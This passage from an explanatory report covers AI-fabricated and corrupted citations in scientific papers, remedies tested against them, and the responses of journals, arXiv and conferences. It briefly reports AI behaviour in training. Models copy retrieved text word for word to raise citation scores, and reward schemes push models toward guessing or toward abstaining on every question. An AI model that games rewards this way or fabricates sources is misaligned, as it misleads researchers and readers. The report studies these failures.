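Their remedy is a small program called clibib. Given a DOI or another identifier, it fetches the bibliographic record from a database, and no language model writes any of it. They tried two ways of using it:

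- **Lookup while writing.** The model has web search and clibib at the same time. It finds the paper, decides what to look up, reads the record and writes the reference.
- **Lookup, then revision.** The model first writes a reference using web search. A separate program fetches the record and checks that the titles roughly match. The model then receives both versions, with no search tools, and replaces its own details with those from the database.

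| Model | Search only | Lookup while writing | Lookup, then revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 81.4% | 86.7% | 92.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.4% | 84.0% | 87.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88.9% | not tested | 94.9% |

Revising references in a separate step raised the share that were completely correct from 50.9% to 78.3%. It introduced errors into 0.8% of the details that had been correct, compared with 4.8% when the model looked up references while writing. Rao and Callison-Burch argue that a model does better when comparing two references is its only task.

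That is plausible, but the two methods also differ in how they get the paper's web address or DOI. In the published procedure for separate revision, the program takes it from the test's own records. When looking up papers while writing, the model had to find it itself. Some of the advantage of separate revision may therefore come from being given the identifier, which a user with only a title would not have.

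It may be better still to export references directly from a database instead of having a model write them. Rao and Callison-Burch cite a test by Szeider on 104 computing papers, in which 82.7% of references exported this way were completely correct, compared with 28.2% for a model with web search. Direct lookup would also have suited the retracted PNAS commentary, since its authors already had a list of PubMed IDs.

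About 11% of the clibib lookups made during writing found no record. When this happens, the model's own version of the reference stays in place. This is reasonable for a real workshop paper that no database lists, but it would also preserve a fabricated reference. The study covered only real papers, so it does not measure that risk.

### Writing only from supplied passages

Software can number the retrieved passages and require the model to attach a passage number to every claim, so that a reader can go straight to the relevant lines instead of searching a whole paper. The model also needs something to write when no passage fits. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* used a prompt that required a source and page for every claim, banned outside knowledge, and supplied the phrase "Not established by the provided sources" for gaps. The tools also had to label each statement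 as a direct finding, an author's interpretation or a conclusion drawn from several articles. NotebookLM still altered quotations under these rules.

*Paper Pilot* (Jha, Chaudhary and Kulkarni, 2026) tested similar rules on two commercial models, which had to write about real arXiv papers. The researchers planted gaps in the evidence and pressed the models to cover every point. Without the rules, the models fabricated up to 25% of their citations and never pointed out a gap. With the rules, they fabricated none and left visible placeholders where evidence was missing. The fabrication result is fairly solid because the researchers checked citations against arXiv's records, but that check does not show whether the cited papers supported the sentences that cited them.

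Paper Pilot also covers a manuscript's own results. Each number must trace back to the code, data and log that produced it, and a human author must approve the work at eight points. So far Jha and colleagues have only preliminary results for this part. Its success would depend on people checking carefully before they approve, and many of the researchers surveyed by Xu and colleagues don't check references carefully.

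### Checking support and revising the draft

A second program can check a draft's citations before readers see it. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (Goo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents one that compares each sentence with the passage it cites. If the passage does not support the sentence, the program looks for a better one among those already retrieved and checks that too. If none does, it marks the citation as unverified and leaves the decision to a person.

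Moving a citation to a different passage has limited benefit. In a test with known answers, a simple word-matching method ranked the right passage first 69% of the time, but in real drafts, most of the sentences that truly lacked support had no better passage to cite.

Automatic deletion would be simpler, but it could remove a lot of good text. Suppose a draft has 100 cited sentences, of which 90 have support. The table shows what five checkers would delete, based on their accuracy on 208 claims that people had labelled.

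| Checker | Unsupported sentences deleted, of 10 | Supported sentences deleted, of 90 |
|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B | 5 | 9 |
| OpenScholar's checker | 9 | 45 |
| GPT-4o | 9 | 49 |
| RAGAS | 10 | 63 |
| DeBERTa-NLI | 10 | 68 |

The losses would probably be smaller in practice, because the labelled claims were harder to judge than ordinary sentences. On the same set of drafts from research tools, the most lenient checker found about 3% of citations unsupported and the strictest about 18%. The checkers also disagreed about which citations were unsupported. When Goo and colleagues compared three of the checkers in pairs, one accepted 60% to 80% of the citations that the other flagged.

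To make the results more predictable, the team lets the user choose what share of unsupported citations to catch. The method starts with n citations that people have labelled as unsupported, and sorts them by the checker's score, lowest first. The cut-off is the score in position

k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up,

where α is the share of unsupported citations that the user is willing to miss. With 99 examples and α = 0.1, k is 90, so the program flags every citation that scores no higher than the 90th example. On average this catches at least 90% of new unsupported citations, provided that they resemble the examples.

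That condition matters because a cut-off based on easy examples can miss harder errors. When the examples were passages that poorly matched the claim, the cut-off caught 90% of similar errors but only 37% of those in which the passage was on the right topic without supporting the claim. Basing the cut-off on harder examples would restore the 90%, but people would then have to review more good sentences. Anyone using the method therefore needs a labelled sample of the errors their own system makes.

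Editing the text after these checks can make their results invalid. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* cites a 2026 study in which AI tools changed the meaning of text when asked only to correct its grammar. The final check that sources support the text should therefore come after all editing is finished.

### Rewards for supported statements

Developers can also try to build support into the model through reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to write answers like the high-scoring ones. For DR Tulu, Shao and colleagues included a reward for citations. A second model reads each claim and gives it two scores. The support score r is 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. The relevance score p is 1 if the cited passage is relevant and 0 if it isn't. A claim with no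 citation gets p = 1, and r = 0 if it needed one. The score for the claim is

f = 2rp / (r + p),

and the reward for the whole answer is 0.6 × (average f) + 0.4 × (share of cited passages that exist).

The table applies this to an imaginary answer about velorin.

| Claim | Citation | r | p | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure fell by 4 mmHg in adults with type 2 diabetes. | The trial | 1 | 1 | 1 |
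| Blood pressure fell in older adults with diabetes. | The trial's abstract | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Velorin prevents strokes. | None | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The average is 0.56 and all the cited passages exist, so the reward is 0.73. Citing the trial for the last claim would not help, because the trial does not support it. Deleting that claim would raise the reward to 0.90. The formula favours leaving out unsupported claims, but by itself it could also favour short answers that avoid difficult points. DR Tulu's main reward counteracts this by scoring the content against a list of criteria. A model writes the list from search results and updates it during training.

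Reinforcement learning raised DR Tulu's citation precision from 65.3 to 90.5 and its citation recall from 51.6 to 71.6. The citation reward may have contributed little to these gains. When Shao and colleagues continued training from step 650 with and without it, the two versions did about equally well on ScholarQA-CS2 by step 1,300. But both had been trained with the reward for the first 650 steps, so it may have helped early on.

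A model can raise its citation precision by copying retrieved text word for word, but the updated content criteria can also penalise this.

A well-supported answer can still leave out important facts. On 47 questions about disease-causing gene variants, DR Tulu was competitive with much larger systems on how well its sources supported its claims, but the GPT-5 and Gemini systems included more of the facts that experts considered essential.

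### Rewards for abstention

Training that scores answers only as right or wrong encourages guessing, just as ordinary tests do. In the experiments in *KARL* (2026), this kind of reward improved accuracy, but the models stopped abstaining. One fix is to give "I don't know" a score between those for a right and a wrong answer, but in the same experiments this often taught models to abstain on every question.

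This happens because a common training method compares each response's score with the average for the same question. Suppose a model responds to a hard question eight times, answering wrongly six times for −1 point each and abstaining twice for 0 points. The average is −0.75, so abstaining scores above average. With no right answer to reinforce, training makes the model more likely to abstain. If most early questions go this way, the model stops trying to answer before training can establish which questions it can get right. *KARL* therefore first lets the model explore what it can answer and only then adjusts how often it abstains.

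*TIAR* (2026) describes an alternative from Wu and colleagues, in which the user sets a threshold t and the model earns 2t − 1 points for abstaining. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, a guess with probability p of being right earns 2p − 1 points on average, so abstaining is better whenever p is below t. For medical references, a user might set t at 0.95, which makes abstaining worth 0.9 points. *TIAR*'s own method adjusts to the difficulty of each question, so the user does not have to choose a threshold.

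A model that abstains more also withholds some answers it would have got right. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a moderate reward for abstaining substantially reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models. The same trade-off appears between OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and o4-mini and, among current models, between Google's Gemini 4 and Claude Fable 5.2. In each pair, the model that abstains more makes fewer errors but gets fewer questions right.

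The trade-off may be worse for references, which none of those results cover. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* tested models without search, and two of the models declined a substantial share of requests. The five models released in 2026 gave a fabricated reference in 35.3% of their responses and a completely correct one in 31.8%. If those five had declined every request, they would have avoided the fabrications but also withheld nearly as many completely correct references. A model that is unsure of a reference should search for the paper, and decline only if the search finds nothing.

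### Which remedy addresses which failure

The table gives the main measured effect of each remedy, including the prompt changes described in earlier sections. A dash means that none of these tests measured an effect.

| Remedy | Fabricated reference | Corrupted reference | Unsupported statement | Overstated finding | Invented result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Nearly eliminated in the best tools | About half of references still have an error | 15.9% of real citations still fail | — | — |
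| Copying database records | — | Fully correct references rise from 50.9% to 78.3% | — | — | — |
| Writing only from supplied evidence | Falls from up to 25% to 0% | — | — | — | Preliminary results only |
| Support check after drafting | — | — | Catches 90% of easy errors, 37% of harder ones | — | — |
| Training with rewards for content and citations | — | — | Citation precision rises from 65.3 to 90.5 | — | — |
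| Training for abstention | — | — | — | — | — |
| Changes to the prompt | — | — | — | Suitable wording rises from 74.6% to 94.9% | Undisclosed fabrication falls from 20.6% to 3.2% |

The row for abstention is empty because researchers measured its effect on short factual questions, which don't fit any of the columns.

The gaps in the last two columns are more worrying. A support check cannot detect an invented result in a source, because a sentence that accurately reports that result will pass. When Goo and colleagues compared their checker's verdicts with whether medical studies had reached a positive or negative conclusion, the agreement was close to zero. They expected this, because the checker tests only whether a passage supports a sentence.

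Overstatement should be easier to catch, because the missing conditions are often in the cited passage. To fill that column, researchers could take a few hundred trial conclusions and write two sentences for each, one faithful and one slightly too broad, as in the dulaglutide example. They could then count how many broad sentences each checker flags and how many faithful ones it wrongly rejects.

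## What journals, preprint servers and conferences do

In August 2026 the JAMA Network, which publishes the medical journal *JAMA* and its sister titles, barred authors from using AI to generate or format references. It recommends reference managers, which build a reference list from stored bibliographic records. The ban on formatting covers the mistake that led to the retraction of the PNAS commentary, whose authors had used Copilot to format a list of PubMed IDs. The table follows the summary in RheumNow's *Updated Guidance for Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Publications* (2026).

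| Use of AI | JAMA Network's rule | Where authors disclose it |
|---|---|---|
| Generating or formatting references | Barred | – |
| Drafting opinion pieces, letters or online comments | Barred | – |
| Literature search, translation, manuscript preparation | Allowed if authors verify the output | Acknowledgment section |
| Research methods and graphs of results | Allowed | Methods section or figure legend |
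| Checking grammar and spelling | Allowed | Nowhere |

Some of the permitted uses can still introduce false references. A chatbot asked to search the literature may return works that don't exist, so the rule depends on authors checking each one. Topaz asked a chatbot only to polish his commentary, and it added a non-existent source. An author who considered that a grammar check would not have had to tell the editor about it.

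### Responsibility and disclosure

Many medical journals follow the recommendations of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), which added a section on AI in January 2026. Under ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors*, authors should explain in the cover letter and the manuscript how they used AI. A chatbot cannot be an author because it cannot take responsibility for the work, so the people who used it are responsible for what it produced. They must provide full citations for quoted material and may not cite AI-generated material as a primary source. Journals may sometimes treat a failure to disclose AI use as misconduct.

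The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises editors in all fields, has taken much the same position since 2023. The *Science* journals were stricter at first. They banned AI-generated text in January 2023 and relaxed the ban that November, according to *Journal-policy landscape on AI authorship* (2026), an anonymous fact sheet. Authors must now report the exact prompt and the version of the tool.

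Few authors disclose AI use. The share of submissions to JAMA Network journals that declared it had risen to only 6%, and a study of 49 BMJ Group journals found a disclosure rate of 5.7% in 2024. By one estimate, 89% of biomedical papers from the end of 2025 showed signs of AI-assisted writing. The dates and methods differ, but such a large gap suggests that most authors who use AI do not report it. According to RheumNow, some authors don't disclose because they fear that editors will judge them unfairly, and others because they don't know how.

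Full disclosure of AI use might help editors decide which manuscripts to check first, but someone would still have to look up the references to find any false ones.

### arXiv's one-year ban

The preprint server arXiv announced a much harsher rule in May 2026. Authors face a one-year ban if a submission contains "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check a language model's output. Examples given by Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, included hallucinated references and a leftover chatbot instruction to replace illustrative data with real numbers, according to 404 Media. arXiv already penalised breaches of its code of conduct, but Dietterich told *Nature* that until recently it had no standard penalty for misusing AI.

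A case goes through these steps:

1. arXiv's detection software, a moderator or a reader's complaint identifies a suspect paper.
2. The chair of the relevant section confirms the evidence, according to The Next Web.
3. arXiv suspends the authors for a year, even for a first offence.
4. The authors can appeal, and moderators consider the appeal.
5. After the year is over, an author can ask arXiv to lift the suspension.

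Dietterich said that after the ban, authors would have to get each paper accepted by a reputable peer-reviewed journal or conference before posting it on arXiv. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, told CERN Courier (2026) in July that the requirement applies only in some cases, depending on the reason for the suspension, and typically ends after three peer-reviewed papers.

arXiv normally holds all co-authors responsible, provided that they agreed to be listed. It would not suspend thousands of physicists because one member of their collaboration posted a bad paper. The collaboration would have to identify and discipline that person, whom arXiv might also suspend. If someone added an author's name without permission, arXiv would generally refer the matter to the institutions involved.

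Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, doubts that arXiv can enforce the ban widely. In Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026), he points out that Zhao and colleagues' estimate implies thousands of affected manuscripts a year, each needing a decision and perhaps an appeal. If 5,000 arrived in a year and arXiv could settle ten cases a week, it would punish about one in ten, and authors might accept that risk. Anna Abalkina of the Free University of Berlin supports the ban. She sees it as aimed mainly at paper mills and says that research has many rules but few ways to enforce them.

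Natalie Khalil, who founded a company that sells AI tools for peer review, objected that a banned researcher would publish elsewhere. Dietterich replied that this is no reason for arXiv to post irresponsible work, and that platforms need to act together.

The ban is one of several measures against the large number of weak papers. Gault (2026) reports that in late 2025 arXiv stopped accepting review articles and position papers in computer science. Since January 2026, new authors have needed an endorsement from an established author. On 1 October arXiv limited each author to two new submissions a month, with no more than three active at once.

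The restriction on review papers does not cover most AI-generated computer science papers, according to estimates in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (Antoniak, 2026). AI-generated text was more common in reviews than in other papers, but because reviews are a small share of all papers, the estimated number of AI-generated non-review papers was almost six times the number of AI-generated reviews. Antoniak also estimates that the restriction could halve the number of papers in one field, Computers and Society.

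### Machine learning conferences

Conferences have an advantage over arXiv because they review every paper before accepting it, and a rejection delays publication by months. For its 2026 meeting, ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, required authors to disclose any use of language models and held them responsible for the result. ICLR could reject a paper without review for breaking either rule.

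Bienz and colleagues' audit of four computing conferences showed that disclosure rules achieve little if nobody checks the references. The organisers of ACL 2026 checked references, but only after accepting the papers.

After GPTZero reported false references in about 1% of the papers NeurIPS had already published from its 2025 conference, the organisers said that such errors do not necessarily invalidate a paper's content.

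### A false reference on its way through a journal

Suppose a manuscript about velorin, the imaginary blood pressure drug, cites the non-existent paper by Lindqvist and Okafor. The journal can first catch this at submission. Taylor & Francis told Retraction Watch that it sends manuscripts back to their authors when references raise concerns. It usually rejects a manuscript if such references make up more than a small proportion of the list or seriously affect the paper's integrity. In May 2026, PLOS was still "exploring options" for screening references across all its journals.

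Topaz's team recommends automated checks before peer review. Editors have to choose the software carefully because manuscripts are confidential. In *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*, the ICMJE tells editors not to upload manuscripts to AI systems that cannot assure confidentiality, unless the authors explicitly agree. Looking up only the references in public databases would reveal much less than uploading the whole manuscript to a chatbot.

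The software will also raise false alarms, so someone has to investigate before the journal accuses anyone. Taylor & Francis returns the manuscript with a question, which lets honest authors supply a missing DOI but also lets careless ones replace one false reference with another.

If the velorin manuscript reaches reviewers, they may notice that they have never heard of Lindqvist and Okafor. One reviewer, commenting on Retraction Watch's article, said he now finds false references almost every week. He seems to be unusual, since most reviewers in Xu and colleagues' survey had never suspected one.

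After acceptance, a publisher could help readers check references by linking each one to its record. *The Lancet* did not do this for the letter that reported Topaz's audit. A reader noticed that the letter's reference list had no DOIs and that the Google Scholar links for two of its ten references returned no results. This makes the works harder to check, but does not mean they are false.

Readers often discover false references after a paper is published. Naddaf and Quill report in *The growing problem of hallucinated citations* that Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist who studies fabricated papers, received an alert that a dental journal had cited him. He did not recognise the reference, whose title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021.

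In another case, a hospital librarian found that 12 of the 14 references in a Springer Nature article on bowel surgery did not exist. The author apologised and supplied a new list of 25 sources, all of which appear to be real. She told Retraction Watch that the corrections changed only the references and that "all claims remain unchanged". This should worry an editor, because the author may have made the claims first and looked for sources afterwards. If so, someone has to check that each new source supports its claim.

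When Topaz's team checked in February 2026, publishers had taken no action on over 98% of the 2,810 papers with fabricated references, so at most about 56 had a correction, retraction or other notice. The figure partly reflects how new the audit was, since some of the papers were only weeks old and many publishers may not have known about the problem. No later count seems to exist. CIDRAP reports that the team wants research-integrity databases to record fabricated references as a separate category, which would make an updated count much easier to produce.

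### Whether to retract the paper

Howard Bauchner, a former editor of *JAMA*, and Frederick Rivara, a former editor of *JAMA Pediatrics*, argue in a commentary published with the audit that journals should retract any paper with a hallucinated reference. They write that people who agree to be authors take responsibility for the entire paper, and that retractions might make other authors check their references. David Resnik, who studies research integrity at the US National Institutes of Health, thinks the decision should depend on how the reference supports the study's results. Topaz agrees, and favours a correction for one or two incidental false references.

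Mohammad Hosseini and Resnik distinguish references that serve as data from those that do not. In a systematic review, the cited studies are the evidence, so removing one can change the result. A study that counts citations also treats them as data. By contrast, a trial's introduction may cite earlier work only to explain why the question matters.

Topaz uses the paper on joining the ureters to the bowel, in which 18 of the 30 references checked were false, as an example of a case for retraction. Bauchner and Rivara's rule leads to the same result. If the paper is a review, the case for retraction is simple, because most of its checkable evidence does not exist. If it reports the surgeons' own patients, their measurements could be sound, but so many false references would still be a strong reason to inspect the patient data before leaving the paper in print.

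A trial of 500 patients with one false reference in its introduction is a harder case. Under Bauchner and Rivara's rule, the journal would retract it, and later systematic reviews would probably leave out all 500 patients. That could make the evidence worse, because leaving out one trial can change the conclusion of a meta-analysis. Leaving the trial out is right if someone made up the data, but a serious mistake if the only fault was the false reference.

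The strict rule is easier to apply because editors don't have to decide how important each reference is. Authors have an incentive to call a false reference incidental, as the bowel surgery case suggests. But COPE's guidelines have long described retraction as a way to correct the literature, not to punish authors, and Bauchner and Rivara's hope that retractions will make others more careful relies partly on punishment. Their rule would also affect many papers with minor faults, since most of the papers flagged in Topaz's audit had only one or two fabricated references.

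The better rule is to judge a false reference by its role in the paper, provided the editor does not rely on the authors' word. An editor could check the remaining references and ask to see the data, then correct the paper if the editor finds no other problems. This takes more work than automatically retracting the paper or quickly replacing the reference list.

Journals have retracted papers with false references, including the PNAS commentary, a paper in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*, and a study of fertility in Hong Kong in *China Population and Development Studies*. The Hong Kong study's corresponding author said that a doctoral student had used AI to organise the references and had not checked them. He maintained that the research itself was sound. The two sides disagree about how much that matters, and Bauchner and Rivara would retract such a paper either way.

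### Whether it is research misconduct

A retraction does not establish misconduct. US federal rules define research misconduct as fabrication, falsification or plagiarism, and fabrication as making up data or results. The rules exclude honest error and require that the person acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly and departed significantly from accepted practice.

A false reference therefore raises two questions: whether it counts as data, and what the author knew. Hosseini and Resnik argue that it might qualify as misconduct if it meets three conditions:

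- A researcher used an AI tool that produced a non-existent citation.
- The citation functions as data because it directly supports the findings.
- The researcher was indifferent to the risk of fabrication and did not check the output.

The ureter paper could meet all three conditions if it is a review and its authors copied the references from a chatbot without looking any of them up. The false reference in the trial's introduction does not meet the second condition, however careless the authors were. A journal could still correct or retract the paper under its own rules.

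Recklessness is easier to argue now than in early 2023, when many users did not know that chatbots invent sources. An author who submits to a JAMA Network journal today can read its explicit ban on AI-generated references. An investigator would still need evidence of what happened, such as the chatbot conversation or the manuscript's history. Topaz regards many isolated false references as honest mistakes, but some readers of Retraction Watch replied that using a chatbot's output without checking it should never count as an honest mistake.

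Journals usually leave others to decide whether authors committed misconduct. Renee Hoch, head of publication ethics at PLOS, told Retraction Watch that misconduct involves intent and that research institutions decide whether it occurred. arXiv's ban requires evidence that the authors did not check the AI output, but no proof of intent.

### Whether sanctions work

There is no good evidence yet that any of these penalties reduces false references. The only early figures, on arXiv's limit on submissions, are not encouraging. arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026. In October, the first month of the limit, it received a record 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That is a rise of 4.4%, compared with an average of about 2.8% a month over the previous two years.

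One month is too short to judge the limit, and a count of submissions doesn't measure their quality. The limit affects only people who submit more than two papers a month. Brian Nosek, who directs the Center for Open Science, told *Nature* that he has informal evidence that a small number of people produce much of the AI-generated slop. If so, bans and limits could raise the average quality of submissions without reducing their number much. But a research group could get around the limit by having its members take turns submitting.

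Sigurðsson told CERN Courier that tools for detecting unchecked AI text don't stay useful for long, because the models change and users adapt to arXiv's measures. Ella Flemyng of Cochrane points to the pressure on researchers to publish more and faster, which a ban does not relieve.

Researchers could use Zhao and colleagues' method to test the effect of arXiv's ban, by comparing the rates of false references before and after May 2026 on arXiv and on a preprint server without a ban. Newer models should reduce false references on both servers, so a larger fall on arXiv would suggest that the threat of a ban had made authors check their references.
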